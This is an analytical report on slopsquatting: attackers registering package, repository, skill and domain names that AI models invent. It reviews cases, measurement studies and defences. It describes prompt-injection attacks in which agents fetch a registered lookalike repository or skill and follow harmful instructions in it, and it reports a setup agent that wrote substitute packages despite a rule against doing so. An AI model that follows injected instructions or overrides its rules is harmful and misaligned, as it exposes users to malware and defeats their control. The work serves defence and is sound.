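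Published instructions probably led to more downloads. By February 2024, the installation guide for GraphTranslator, a research project at the Chinese company Alibaba, told readers to install huggingface-cli. The project later corrected the guide. Lanyado found that several large companies used or recommended the package in their code repositories. The Register's *AI hallucinates software packages and devs download them* (2024) attributed this to bad advice from AI. That may be right, but there is no public record of how Alibaba's developers came to use the name.

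Lanyado's package was harmless, so this was a demonstration rather than an attack. It showed that a package name that models repeatedly invent can attract thousands of downloads, and that a malicious package with the same name could have run code on many of the computers that downloaded it. It did not show how many of the downloads happened because of models.

### PhantomRaven and unused-imports

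In October 2025, Koi Security (2025) reported a campaign it named PhantomRaven, which involved 126 malicious npm packages. They had appeared since August and had more than 86,000 downloads in total. The packages themselves contained only a harmless greeting, but each listed a dependency at a web address outside npm. The installer fetched this hidden package and ran its code, which collected email addresses and details of the computer and its build systems.

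Koi argued that the attacker behind PhantomRaven had chosen names that models invent. One of its examples was unused-imports, which resembles eslint-plugin-unused-imports, a real add-on for the code checker ESLint. Koi wrote that an AI assistant "might suggest" the shorter name, but didn't describe a test in which one did. Koi also claimed that victims had installed the packages because AI recommended them. Its evidence was that other published packages listed PhantomRaven packages as dependencies, but this doesn't show where the developers of those other packages had found the names.

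The package unused-imports is on Koi's list of PhantomRaven packages, though articles about slopsquatting sometimes present it as a separate case. *What is Slopsquatting?*, which Durnas wrote for the security company Aikido, includes a made-up exchange in which Claude offers to install unused-imports. Durnas thinks slopsquatting is already happening but concedes that Aikido cannot prove what attackers intend with such names.

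The package still had 233 downloads a week in early February 2026. Durnas suggests these could come from AI recommendations, outdated documentation or projects that already depended on the package. npm has since blocked the name.

Another, simpler explanation is that the name came from ESLint configuration files. Developers can leave out the prefix `eslint-plugin-` in these files, so "unused-imports" appears in many real projects, where an attacker could find it. A developer in a hurry could mistake it for the name of the package, and a model could learn the same mistake from the same files. The name may therefore catch people who follow a model's advice, even if the person who registered it never consulted one.

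Other names in the campaign also seem to come from existing code. Sonatype's *PhantomRaven* (2025) added 83 packages to the list and described the names as impersonating companies such as Adobe and Airbnb. One package, some-other-config-you-use, reads like a placeholder from an example configuration file. Another had a version numbered 99.0.0, a typical choice for dependency confusion.

Three more waves, totaling 88 packages, followed between November 2025 and February 2026. *The Return of PhantomRaven* (Misal and Raj, 2026), written for the security company Endor Labs, traced them to the same attacker, who had used more than 50 throwaway npm accounts. Many of the packages were named after real add-ons for the JavaScript tools Babel and ESLint, but without the usual prefixes. Misal and Raj call this slopsquatting too, but they explain one large group of names as a bet that developers would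 forget to type a prefix, which is a human mistake.

Whether the campaign was an attack is also disputed. In March 2026 the packages' author told Endor Labs that there had been no malicious intent and that the data was meant to show companies they were vulnerable and to support bug-bounty reports. This explanation fits an account name from the first wave that contained "hackerone", the name of a bug-bounty platform. The author also removed the data-collecting code from one of the servers.

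Misal and Raj softened their article in response, and noted that no passwords or other secrets appeared to have been taken. Koi had said the first wave stole credentials, but 257 of the 259 lines of the hidden code were identical in every wave, so the later finding probably applies to the first wave too.

Even so, Endor Labs had good reasons to class the packages as malware. The packages collected far more data than a researcher would need to prove an installation, and they contained no notice to users about an experiment. The author could have replaced the hidden code with something worse at any time, because it was on the author's own server.

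### WEL1DROPPER

The packages in the August 2026 campaign were clearly malicious. An attacker published more than 700 of them on npm within 48 hours. As soon as a program loaded one, the package downloaded software that could steal data and give the attacker control of the computer. The packages did not need an installation script, so npm's new default of blocking such scripts would not have stopped them.

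The link to AI comes from OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages*. Despite its title, the article says only that the names "appear" to be slopsquatted or randomly generated, and it describes no test of whether a model would produce any of them. The Hacker News (2026) repeated the sentence about the names as a quotation from Paul McCarty, an OpenSourceMalware researcher.

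Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* (2026) counted 846 packages and explained their names without mentioning that AI models invent package names. Many names combined a recurring term, such as "bigops" or "bnpl" (short for "buy now, pay later"), with other words. A simple script could produce hundreds of such names. Sonatype also found that many version numbers began with 35, which is unusually high for new packages and would help with dependency confusion.

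The likely targets support the same conclusion. The Mac version of the malware contained addresses belonging to a Russian bank and a payments company. One address began with "nexus", the name of a program that many companies use to host their private packages. Malware that can reach such an address may be running inside the bank's network, though OpenSourceMalware warns that the addresses could be decoys.

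OpenSourceMalware suspects that the campaign grew out of an earlier one, from April and May 2026, that also focused on Russian banks and mobile payments. The evidence as a whole suggests that the attacker was imitating companies' internal packages rather than collecting names from a chatbot.

Other attackers used that method in the same year. Microsoft (2026) reported malicious npm packages, published on 28 and 29 May, whose names mirrored those of real internal company packages. So a name that looks like a model's invention may have been copied from a company.

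### What happened to 2,282 invented names

The reports on PhantomRaven and WEL1DROPPER began with malicious packages and then tried to explain their names. Churilov instead began with 2,282 names that five models had invented in April 2026. By early November, people had registered 25 of them (1.1%), 22 on PyPI and three on npm.

On 29 April Churilov privately sent the list of universal names to PyPI's security staff and Socket, and the next day accidentally published it in the project's public code repository. Churilov noticed in July but did not remove the last copies under the project's control until 7 November, and somebody else's copy is still online. The mistake turned the check into an experiment, because if attackers look for such lists, they should have registered the published names more often than similar unpublished ones.

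The published group was the 104 universal names, 13 of which had also appeared in earlier versions of the paper. The main comparison group was 128 unpublished names that exactly four of the five models had invented. Churilov sorted the names into categories by length and by how often the models produced them, and compared only the categories that contained names from both groups. This left 87 published and 101 unpublished names.

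None of the 87 published names had been registered, compared with two of the 101 unpublished names. This difference of two percentage points could easily be due to chance. If publication made no difference, two registrations spread at random over the 188 names would both fall in the unpublished group 29% of the time and both in the published group 21% of the time, so they would fall in the same group half the time (*p* = 0.50).

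The 95% confidence interval for the effect of publication runs from a fall of 6.9 percentage points to a rise of 2.5. A large effect is therefore unlikely, but a small one could have gone unnoticed. If publication had doubled the registration rate from 1% to 2%, the chance of seeing no registrations among 87 names would still be 0.98^87, or about 17%. By Churilov's own calculation, the study could reliably detect only a rise from 1% to about 10.5% or more.

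It is also unclear whether any attacker saw the list. People downloaded the archived copy only 20 times, and Churilov knows of just one public copy of the repository. The result is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if someone published such names in a widely read article.

Someone registered one of the published names 47 days after it became public, but the package was empty. The main comparison excluded this name because no unpublished name was in the same category of frequency and length. It was one of 13 names printed in the paper itself, and none of the other 91 published names was registered. This is weak evidence that printing a name attracts more attention than leaving it in a repository (*p* = 0.13).

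| What the 25 registered packages contained | Number |
|---|---|
| Malware, which npm removed | 1 |
| Nothing | 2 |
| Files that Churilov did not inspect | 22 |

One of the two empty packages is labelled a name reservation in its description. The malicious package is the strongest case of slopsquatting so far, because the model suggested the name before anyone registered it. Churilov does not name the package or report whether anyone installed it.

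The evidence that it was malicious is a record in OSV, a public database of vulnerabilities and malware. OSV also has records for disputed packages, such as *MAL-2026-1560* (2026), which describes a package from PhantomRaven, whose author claims to have been doing research. An OSV record is good evidence of a package's harmful behavior, but it doesn't prove what the author intended.

The order of events also does not show that the attacker got the name from a model. The attacker may have found it in a configuration file or thought of it independently. The difference matters little to a developer who installs the package on a model's advice, but it is very important for estimating how many attackers use models to find names.

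Churilov compared published inventions with unpublished ones, but not with equally plausible names that no model had invented. That comparison would help show whether people are taking names from models, since some developers will independently choose a sensible name that a model had already guessed. If people register 1% of all plausible names every six months anyway, coincidence is enough to explain the 25 registrations Churilov found. If the usual rate is much lower, somebody may be collecting names from models.

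### Names with a history of malware

Churilov also found that the models suggested at least 23 package names previously used for malware that the registries had already removed. Thirteen were on npm and ten on PyPI.

In these cases the malware appeared before the models suggested its names, so the cases do not show that attackers copied names from models. The models may have learned the names from the malicious packages, or from the many web pages that warn about them. The attacker and the model may also have independently arrived at the same obvious name or common mistake.

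Churilov calls such names natural targets for slopsquatting because models keep suggesting them. The risk is lower for the 13 npm names because npm has replaced the packages with harmless placeholders, and an outsider can't take over a name while npm holds it. The ten PyPI packages are gone, but Churilov did not report whether PyPI has blocked anyone from registering their names again.

The figure of 23 is a minimum. Models also suggested 15 npm packages that had been withdrawn from the registry, and two of those have malware records as well.

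### Why registrations and downloads mislead

A registered package whose name was flagged as an invention is not necessarily an attack. Raj and Sahu call the flagged packages that were already on PyPI "squats or low-quality lookalikes", but their detector judged them by their metadata and did not find malware in them. The packages included `taskgraph`, from Firefox maker Mozilla, and `haystack`, an older name for a project now called haystack-ai.

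Researchers and defenders have also registered invented package names. Lanyado registered huggingface-cli to run a test, and an Aikido researcher registered react-codeshift before an attacker could.

Download numbers are even harder to interpret. The 86,000 downloads reported for PhantomRaven average fewer than 700 per package, and Koi did not publish a control like Lanyado's nonsense package. The 233 weekly downloads of unused-imports could come from very few computers, since a single server that downloaded the package every hour would account for 168 of them.

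Even a count of the real people who tried to install a package would not show whether a model had suggested it to them. In The Register's *AI code suggestions sabotage software supply chain* (2025), Seth Larson said that attempted installs caused by models are difficult, and probably impossible, to count unless the companies that run the models share more data.

Those companies could also help with individual cases. A coding agent's log can show that the model chose a name by itself, when it did so and whether the installation succeeded. Together with a copy of the malicious package, such a log could establish the fifth point for at least one victim.

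### How common is the attack?

In Churilov's data, at least one of the 2,282 invented names was registered with malware. If all 22 uninspected packages were also malicious, the total would be 23, so roughly 0.04% to 1% of the invented names were used for malware within about six months. The share is probably near the bottom of that range, since nobody seems to have reported the other 22 packages as malware.

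The range applies only to these names. Attackers could collect other names from small local models, which invent far more, or from requests that Churilov did not try. The study could also have missed a package that somebody published and deleted before November. Two more names might have been universal, but Churilov left them out because they belonged to removed malware with no surviving creation date.

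A likely reason the attack seems so rare is that attackers have better options, such as hijacking a package that already has users. A newly registered name reaches only the developers who happen to receive it from a model. Cost doesn't explain the apparent rarity, because registering a name is free and Churilov spent only about $1,160 on the models' answers.

In the same week of August 2026, while OpenSourceMalware was tracking WEL1DROPPER, Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026) described a worm that used stolen npm credentials to add malicious code to more than 400 real packages. Together, those packages had over 1.3 billion downloads a month. Most of those downloads would not have contained the worm, but its potential reach was thousands of times greater than the 30,000 downloads Lanyado's package received in three months.

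## What changes when agents act on invented names themselves?

An agent can invent a name, fetch whatever a stranger has registered under it and run it before anyone has read the name. The stranger doesn't need to supply a program, because agents also follow instructions they find in text files. Researchers have demonstrated this with test copies of real projects, and one invented package name has spread through files written for agents. But the highest reported rates come from tests of new projects or from prompts designed to cause mistakes.

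### The checks that disappear

A developer who gets a package name from a chatbot can look it up, decide not to install it, or notice the error if the package doesn't exist. An agent takes over all of these steps unless it has to ask permission.

People soon stop reading an agent's permission prompts closely, a problem that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the figure doesn't show how many bad ones people miss. Auto mode asks less often and relies more on automatic security checks. Mboizi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Makes Claude Code Auto Mode the Default for Paid Users* that it became the default for Pro, Max and Team users on 14 August 2026. Anthropic found that auto mode did at least as well as manual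 review on every measure tested, which is plausible if people approve nearly everything.

Even a careful person may learn little from a confirmation prompt. The tool npx, which comes with npm, can fetch a package and run it with a single command. It first shows the package's name and asks whether to proceed, but it doesn't show who published the package or when, as the Aikido researcher Eriksen points out in *npx Confusion*. npm's new block on installation scripts doesn't solve the problem, because npx also runs the package after installing it.

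If a package doesn't exist, the agent receives the error and may work around it. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* tested a setup agent running on Qwen3.5 Plus with packages it couldn't obtain. The agent wrote its own replacement in all 16 runs where the prompt had no rule against doing so, and in 15 of the 24 runs where it had one. An agent might do the same for an invented package. Its replacement wouldn't bring in a stranger's code, but the developer may never learn that the name was wrong.

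*Harmless Yet Harmful* (2026) gives some idea of how often agents install invented packages. The study is about an attack, but in its comparison runs, which gave the agents an ordinary skill file, the install rate for invented packages was 3.3% for Claude Code and about 1% for OpenCode and OpenHands. The researchers measured naming and installing on separate tasks, so the results don't show how often an agent that invents a name then installs it.

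### Why a text file can be enough

Copying a repository doesn't normally run its code, so a developer who copies the wrong one can still notice the mistake. But an agent usually reads some of the files to find out how to use the project, and it may treat instructions in them as part of its task.

Hiding instructions in material that a model will read is called *prompt injection*. It works because the model receives the user's request and that material as one stream of text and can't reliably tell which parts it should follow. *YUL* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of coding agents, which "read untrusted text and act on it". If an agent can run commands, a sentence telling it to run one can do as much damage as a program containing the same command.

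Agent skills are even riskier, because agents are supposed to follow them. A malicious skill may contain only ordinary English, so a scanner that searches for harmful code won't detect it.

### One invented name in 237 repositories

The npm name react-codeshift shows how a single mistake can reach many agents. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traced the name to 17 October 2025, when someone added 47 AI-generated agent skills to a public GitHub repository in one batch, apparently without reviewing them. At least two of the skills included instructions for agents to run react-codeshift through npx to update old code that used React, a library for building web pages.

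No such package existed. The name blends jscodeshift, a real tool that rewrites code automatically, with react-codemod, which does the same for React code. The commands included plausible file paths inside the nonexistent package.

Eriksen started looking for npx commands with unpublished names in July 2025. In December he extended the search to GitHub, where react-codeshift appeared in more than 200 repositories. By 14 January 2026, when he registered the name with an empty package, it appeared in 237, none of them a major project. About 100 were direct copies that kept the skill in its original place. One user had copied the skill into more than 30 repositories, and somebody had translated it into Japanese.

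Once the invented name react-codeshift was in a skill, an agent could request it just by following its instructions correctly, so even a model that never invents names could install the package. Correcting the original skill doesn't automatically correct its copies, which may end up in training data. A March 2026 audit, shown on skills.sh's *react-modernization* (2026), describes a version of the skill that uses the real jscodeshift, but still warns that the skill runs code fetched from the web.

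The new package had about 74 downloads on its first day, then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 over the next five days. Eriksen says unused packages normally get 60 to 100 downloads from scanners and mirrors on the first day and none afterwards, so he attributes the later downloads to agents following the skills. This is plausible, but a person could also have pasted the command, or another researcher might have been investigating the name.

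Eriksen calls the case slopsquatting, but it was a defensive registration, with no attacker involved.

### Ordinary documentation makes the same mistake

Eriksen's wider search began with a mistake in the official documentation for MikroORM, a database library. He ran an npx command from the instructions, and npm returned an error because the package didn't exist. He then searched the introductory files and scripts of packages across npm for similar cases. Aikido registered 128 unclaimed names, 14 in July 2025 and the rest in January 2026.

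The most downloaded names came from confusing a command with the package that contains it, as with `huggingface-cli`. For example, `cucumber-js` is a command in the testing package `@cucumber/cucumber`. If that package is already installed, npx finds the command on the computer and runs it, which may be why maintainers don't notice the problem. Otherwise, npx looks in the registry for a package named `cucumber-js`.

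The 128 packages had 121,539 downloads in seven months, and three of them accounted for 79%. Automated scanning explains only a small part of this, since at 60 to 100 downloads per release, one release of each package would add about 7,700 to 12,800. But as with `huggingface-cli`, repeated downloads by build servers may have inflated the total.

One of the three, `openapi-generator-cli`, was getting about 570 downloads a day in the latest week, compared with two or three for `react-codeshift` after its first day. In Eriksen's data, ordinary documentation errors led to far more downloads than the model's invention. The comparison is uneven because the documentation errors involved popular tools, while the model's invention appeared only in minor repositories. Agents can follow either kind of instruction and may account for some of the 128 packages' downloads.

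The number of places that mention a name is a poor guide to its downloads. `styleguidist` appeared in 246 npm packages but had only 805 downloads, while `cucumber-js` appeared in 28 and had 32,110.

### Why new, popular projects are most exposed

Developers often ask an agent to copy a GitHub project by name alone. The address also includes the owner's account name, which the model has to remember, look up or guess. Spira, Cohen and colleagues showed how often models guess wrongly in *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (July 2026). They call registering these wrong names to carry out attacks "adversarial HalluSquatting".

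The researchers asked six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for a command to copy each of 15 repositories, and repeated each request 100 times. The answers gave a wrong address 92.4% of the time for ten recently popular projects created in 2025, compared with 0.9% for five projects created between 2013 and 2018. A model gave the right address for a recent project only if the project was created before the model's training cutoff.

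Recently popular projects are the most exposed because many people ask for them before models have learned their addresses. An obscure new project has few users to mislead, and models can already give the addresses of famous old ones. But the old and recent projects also differed in popularity. Each old project had at least 180,000 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, while the recent ones had between about 8,000 and 51,000. The old projects would probably appear more often in training data even if both groups were the same age.

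An attacker can use only some of the wrong addresses. In 27% of answers about recent projects, the account name was free to register. Many other answers named somebody else's account, where an outsider can't add a repository, and some contained an obvious placeholder.

Models from different companies rarely invented the same address. The answers about the recent projects contained 1,616 different addresses, and only 18 of them were both free to register and produced by more than one model. For one project that the researchers studied separately, however, five of the six models gave the same non-existent address most often.

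Results also depended on whether an agent looked up the address. In the command-line version of the coding tool Cursor, Claude Opus 4.5 gave no wrong addresses in 155 answers about recent projects, but it was wrong 72% of the time without tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which searched in only 31% of runs, was still wrong 71.5% of the time.

### What "up to 100%" means

The paper's abstract gives rates of "up to 85%" for repositories and "up to 100%" for skills. SecurityWeek's *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* repeats both figures, but the body of the paper also includes rates of up to 100% for repositories.

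An "up to" figure is the worst result among the combinations the researchers tried, so testing more combinations can raise it but not lower it. It doesn't show what a typical user would encounter. The share of answers with an address available to register ranged from 2.8% to 58% for the ten recent projects. "Up to 58%" would be accurate, but 58% is more than twice the average of 27%.

The researchers tested 14 skills from ClawHub, a marketplace for the open-source personal assistant OpenClaw. Each skill has a display name and a separate identifier, and an assistant can get the identifier wrong when it works from the display name. In 127 of 140 trials (91%), the assistant chose an identifier that was available to register. But the researchers had picked skills whose names were likely to cause this problem, so the result isn't an average for the more than 56,000 skills on ClawHub.

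The skill errors also transferred between models. For one popular skill, four models from Anthropic and OpenAI chose the same wrong identifier in 38 of 40 trials.

### Testing the attack, and reporting it

Spira and colleagues registered some of the wrong names to see whether agents would act on them. They filled these with copies of the real projects and skills, so anyone who fetched one by accident would get what they had wanted. Each of six coding assistants fetched the test repository in 7 to 20 of its 20 trials.

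The researchers then tested versions with harmful instructions. Some assistants read the repository's introductory file unprompted, and others read it after an innocent question about how to run the project. The whole attack succeeded in 20% to 65% of trials with the coding assistants and 40% to 100% with the personal assistants. In the skill tests, only one model fully inspected a skill's scripts before running them, and it still ran the harmful code in four of ten trials.

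The paper gives two accounts of how the team kept the repository test safe. The ethics section says the team added the harmful instructions only to a downloaded copy on its own device, but the description of the experiment says the team briefly put them in the repository registered on GitHub. The team reports that it made the repository private between experiments, deleted it at the end, and removed its test skills from ClawHub.

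Several companies replied that the problem was outside the scope of their security programs. GitHub said that creating a repository under an available name is expected behaviour and attributed the risk to models and coding tools. Anthropic said that its program excluded hallucinations and that the agents were other companies' products. Cursor and OpenAI also judged the report ineligible for a reward.

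Other companies were more receptive. Google filed a bug for its product team, and Cline, which makes one of the coding assistants, said it would consider warnings. ClawHub agreed that wrong identifiers were a risk and was considering reserving the most dangerous ones. The attack depends on a model's guess, an agent that doesn't check it and a platform that lets a stranger take the name, so each company can point to a part it doesn't control.

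SecurityWeek reports that the researchers notified affected vendors before publication and withheld details that attackers could reuse. But the paper lists two of the tested assistants, Windsurf and Copilot, among those the team still intended to inform.

### Two million web addresses

Agents also open web pages and send data to addresses that models supply. Unit 42's *Phantom Squatting*, a June 2026 report from the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested two small models released in 2025. The researchers used 685,339 prompts about 913 brands and collected 2.1 million different addresses, of which 809,455 (37.3%) did not exist. Security databases had already flagged another 13,229 (0.61%) as malicious, about two-thirds of them for malware.

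The researchers designed the prompts to make the models fail. An AI agent researched each brand's products and websites, then wrote realistic requests that exploited known weaknesses, such as models' tendency to accept a false premise. The researchers removed prompts that were too similar and ignored answers that contained no address. The 37.3% is therefore the share of bad addresses when a model gives an address in response to these prompts, not the chance that an ordinary question produces a bad address.

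Most of the missing addresses are also useless to an outside attacker, because normally only a domain's owner can create them. Nearly half were missing pages on registered domains, and another 39.5% were missing subdomains, such as an `admin.` address under a real company's domain. The remaining 10.8%, about 87,630 addresses, used a domain that nobody had registered, and made up about 4% of all the addresses the models produced.

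Unit 42 nevertheless reports about 250,000 domains that attackers could register. Each address has only one registrable domain, so 87,630 addresses can't contain 250,000 different ones. Unit 42 doesn't explain the discrepancy.

The 13,229 flagged addresses may belong to existing malicious sites that the models learned of from their training data, so they don't show that attackers registered invented names. Unit 42's monitoring gives better evidence. In two cases, a model produced a domain before somebody registered it and put up a site imitating a postal service. The gap was 23 days in one case and 51 in the other. One site was built to steal payment details, and the other offered a malicious Android app.

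The order of events doesn't show that the attackers took the domains from a model, just as it didn't for the malicious npm package in Churilov's study. Criminals have long combined a brand's name with an obvious extra word, and Unit 42 was watching so many domains that some chance matches were likely. In a third case, an attacker had registered the domain 11 months before Unit 42's models produced it, so people and models can arrive at the same name independently. Unit 42 also stresses that the first attacker used an AI coding assistant, but the logs it describes concern building the site, not choosing its domain.

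A security executive quoted in Security Magazine describes another study, in which about a third of the domains a model gave were unregistered, parked or unavailable. That share is close to Unit 42's 37.3%, but it counts domains instead of full addresses and includes domains that already have owners.

### Why the rates are so far apart

The studies count different things, so the percentages in the table don't rank the dangers.

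| What the model named | Wrong or non-existent | Free for an outsider to register | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packages (Churilov) | 3.6–5.0% | Not given as a rate | All mentions |
| Old repositories (Spira and colleagues) | 0.9% | Not given | Answers |
| Recent repositories (Spira and colleagues) | 92.4% | 27% | Answers |
| Web addresses (Unit 42) | 37.3% | About 4% | Different addresses |

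*Skills That Don't Exist* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a broader result for skills than the 14 examples from ClawHub. The researchers sent 15,000 prompts to 12 combinations of models and tools, and between 6.5% and 62.0% of the skill names did not exist. The averages were 36.0% for models and 36.9% for agents.

These are shares of the *different* names that each system produced, which can be much higher than the invented share of all its recommendations. If a model recommends one real skill 90 times and ten invented skills once each, only 10% of its recommendations are invented, but 10 of its 11 different names are, or 91%. The agents also often recommended nothing. Claude Code recommended no skill for 90.9% of the prompts, so its invented share of 34.6% is based on only 234 different names.

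The age of the packages and repositories probably explains much of the remaining gap. Churilov reused prompts collected for the 2024 study, so most of the packages had existed for years when the newer models were trained, but the recent repositories were often newer than the models' training data. Anthropic published the agent-skill standard in December 2025, after the training cutoff of most of the models that Yuan and colleagues tested. Newer training data doesn't fully solve the problem, though. Claude Opus 4.7 had a cutoff in January 2026, and 36.7% of the distinct skill names it produced without search were invented.

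The type of name also affects the risk. A popular package often has one short name that appears in thousands of tutorials. A repository's address adds an owner, and a web address can add a subdomain and a path, so the model has more parts to get wrong. But the extra parts can limit an attacker, because a stranger can't create a page on someone else's domain.

Search helps most when it leads to the exact item. A search for a repository can find its official page, which shows the owner's name, but a search for an invented skill may find many pages about the task its name describes, even though no registry lists that skill. With search on and instructions to check first, 49.4% of the distinct skill names Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave were still invented.

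## Which defences work?

Checking that a package exists catches nearly all invented names but misses the ones an attacker has registered. A list of approved packages protects developers better, and a registry can block an invented name for everyone at once. Nobody seems to have measured how many malicious installs any defence prevents, so the arguments for each one rely mostly on how it works.

### Checking that the package exists

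Suppose a model mentions 1,000 packages and invents 40 of them. If people have registered 1% of the invented names, as in Churilov's study, looking up each name in the registry stops 39.6 of the 40 on average. The other 0.4, or one in every 2,500 mentions, pass the check, and these are the only invented names that could carry malware.

Most of the 25 registered names in the study probably don't carry malware, and only one is known to have done so. If models mention the registered names about as often as their other inventions, that would lower the risk of malware to about one mention in 62,500. An attacker who picked a name that models repeat constantly would reach many more people.

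The 39.6 names that the check stops would have failed to install anyway, so the check is more useful when someone writes down a name for later use. If the person who published the skills containing react-codeshift had looked up the name that day, they would have found it missing from the registry, and it might never have reached 237 repositories.

Names that belong to old, unrelated packages pass the check too. Schipper found that `faiss` on PyPI was released only once, in 2019, while people who want the search library of that name now need `faiss-cpu`. According to Schipper, `haystack` on PyPI searches a program's memory for data structures and is unrelated to haystack-ai, a toolkit for building AI applications. Raj and Sahu describe `haystack` as that toolkit's former name.

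Schipper also looked up every package that coding agents had tried to install on one computer in August 2026. Only one of the 34 names was missing from the registries, and it belonged to Schipper's own unpublished tool. An early version of Schipper's script had mistaken the words "installation", "both" and "binaries" for package names, and all three were registered. The sample is tiny, but it shows that a successful lookup proves little now that the registries hold millions of names.

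A failed lookup is ambiguous as well. In a forum discussion of *PEP 752*, a proposal for reserving groups of names on PyPI, one participant described a name that returned "not found" although somebody had apparently reserved it. A missing package's name may therefore be free, held by somebody who hasn't published anything, or blocked by PyPI, and an attacker can register it only if it is free.

### What developers and their tools can do

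An *allowlist* is a list of the packages that a team may install. It stops an invented name whether or not an attacker has registered it, unless someone approves the name by mistake. Someone has to review every new package, so an allowlist suits a bank better than a student trying out libraries.

*PackMonitor* checks a model's output against a list of package names as the model writes. When it detects an install command, it blocks every token that cannot lead to a listed name. If the list held only `pypdf` and `python-docx`, a model that had written `py` could continue only with `pdf` or `thon-docx`. The system prepares the list in advance so the check adds little delay.

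Restricting a model to package names that exist on PyPI would still allow attackers' packages, and a model that was about to invent a name could choose a real but unsuitable one instead. A shorter list of approved packages would reduce both problems. But only someone who controls how the model picks its tokens can restrict it this way, and most customers of commercial models can't.

A *lockfile* records the exact version of every package in a project, usually with a checksum that reveals any change to the files. It protects packages that the project already uses. When attackers compromised LiteLLM, a real library for calling AI models, people downloaded the bad versions 119,000 times before PyPI quarantined them. *PSF Security Engineer Update (PyCon US 2026)* (Larson, 2026) estimates that 40–50% of installs did not specify an exact version.

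A lockfile does much less against an invented name, because the first installation would record the attacker's package as the correct one. It does make the new package visible to anyone who reviews the change. OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, describes a scanner that checks each proposed change to a project against a list of known malicious packages, but it can catch an attacker's package only after somebody has reported it.

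Developers can also refuse packages that are less than, say, two weeks old. Some installers, including uv for Python and pnpm for JavaScript, have a setting for this. The delay gives security companies time to find malware, but they sometimes take longer. The first PhantomRaven packages appeared in August 2025, and Koi Security didn't report the campaign until October. An attacker can also register a name early and wait out the delay. Delays hold back urgent security fixes too, so teams need a way to make exceptions.

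PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old, according to its July announcement, quoted in Willison (2026). This makes package ages more trustworthy. Before the change, someone with a stolen password could have added a malicious file to a years-old release, and a tool that checked only the release date would have accepted it. The rule doesn't affect newly registered names.

A *sandbox* limits the damage by running the agent and its packages away from the developer's files and passwords. This matters because credentials have become prime targets, according to Larson's slides. But if the developer accepts the agent's work, the malicious package may end up on the company's servers, where it runs with real credentials. The sandbox therefore gives the developer time to inspect the package, but the inspection is still necessary.

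The makers of coding agents can require an agent to search before it fetches anything, for example by blocking the install function until the agent has looked up the name. Searching helped a lot in Spira and colleagues' repository tests, but much less with agent skills in Yuan and colleagues' study.

It also matters where the agent searches. Searching the registry only repeats the existence check, and a web search may turn up a page the attacker wrote. The safest source is usually the documentation of the project the developer wants, because it gives the install command, though even that can be wrong, as MikroORM's was.

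### What registries can block

A registry can protect people who have never heard of slopsquatting. PyPI refuses a new project if its name clashes with Python's standard library, is too similar to an existing project's name or is on the administrators' list of prohibited names. When an administrator prohibits a name that a model invented, nobody can register it, so the install command keeps failing.

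These rules already cover many invented names. In spring 2026, PyPI's security staff told Churilov that outsiders could register 41 of the Python names on the earlier list of universal names. The count published at the time was 109 Python names, so more than half were unavailable. That share is rough, because a few of the listed packages already existed and the count was later corrected.

PyPI's similarity rule ignores capital letters, dots, hyphens and underscores, and treats lookalike characters as the same, turning "l" and "i" into "1" and "o" into "0". `Pillow` and `pil-low` both become `p1110w`, so PyPI would refuse the second name. npm also has a similarity rule. Aikido traces the problem of lookalike packages on npm to at least 2017, when an attacker published `crossenv` to catch people looking for `cross-env`.

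A stricter rule against registering any name a single edit away from an existing package could block more invented names. It would cover 54 of the 104 universal names, and those 54 account for 58% of the times the models mentioned a universal name. It would also turn away many honest developers, since PyPI has hundreds of thousands of names and npm has millions, and short names are often one letter apart by chance.

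Warnings would be gentler than refusals, but they have a similar problem. In the forum thread *Typo squatting on PyPI*, one participant objected that false alarms would bring complaints from users of legitimate packages. The people who suggest such checks rarely have to answer those complaints.

Registries could use their logs of failed requests to decide which names to block. Timkovich (2017), in *Malicious packages on PyPI*, suggested automatically blocking the missing names that people requested most often, and expected this to cause little inconvenience. Earlier in the same discussion, Donald Stufft, who worked on PyPI, had written that the main obstacle was finding someone with time to build it. Larson and Nesbitt were still discussing using the logs as a possibility in 2025.

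The main advantage of using the logs is that a registry wouldn't need to know why people wanted a name. Blocking it would help whether the requests came from a model's invention, a typing error or a company's internal package. But PyPI could block a name that a new project wanted, because people had already tried to install it. Someone could also send thousands of fake requests to get a rival's future name blocked, so an administrator would probably have to review the list of blocked names.

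PyPI has few people to do that. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook reports that PyPI has one full-time safety and security engineer, and that people created 130,000 new projects there in 2025, about 360 a day. By mid-2026, Larson put the rate at more than 900 a day. PyPI had also received over 2,800 malware reports in about a year, nearly eight a day.

Outsiders can help by sending PyPI's administrators names to block. In *PyPI as a Project repository vs. Name registry*, someone answering a question about misspelled names asked people to email such names to the administrators, because the writer had no way to generate common typos. A researcher with a list of package names invented by a model can send it in the same way.

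Reporting names to npm is harder. When Churilov tried in April 2026, npm's security mailbox no longer accepted outside reports, and its support site directed registry problems to a bug-bounty programme that didn't suit academic research. Churilov went to the security company Socket instead, which judged that outsiders could register 12 of the 18 npm names. npm's own placeholders protect a name only after an attacker has used it for malware.

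### Detectors that look beyond existence

Since a registered name can still be dangerous, some detectors also examine the package's age, its description and the people behind it. Raj and Sahu built a two-layer detector for small models that people run themselves. The first layer looks up the name on PyPI. If the name is missing, the detector checks it against a list of 24 import names that differ from their install names, such as `cv2` for `opencv-python`, before flagging it as invented.

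If the package exists, the second layer scores it on ten features. Eight concern the name, including its length and whether it contains words such as "super" or "magic". The other two are the number of maintainers and whether the package links to GitHub. When the detector flags a package, the system prompts the model again, and after a second failure it passes the request to a larger model.

The researchers wrote 300 prompts, 105 of them meant to provoke inventions. Llama 3.1 8B's answers passed the detector on the first attempt for 186 prompts. A retry produced passing answers for another 28, and the larger Llama 3.3 70B did so for 14 more, for a total of 228, or 76%.

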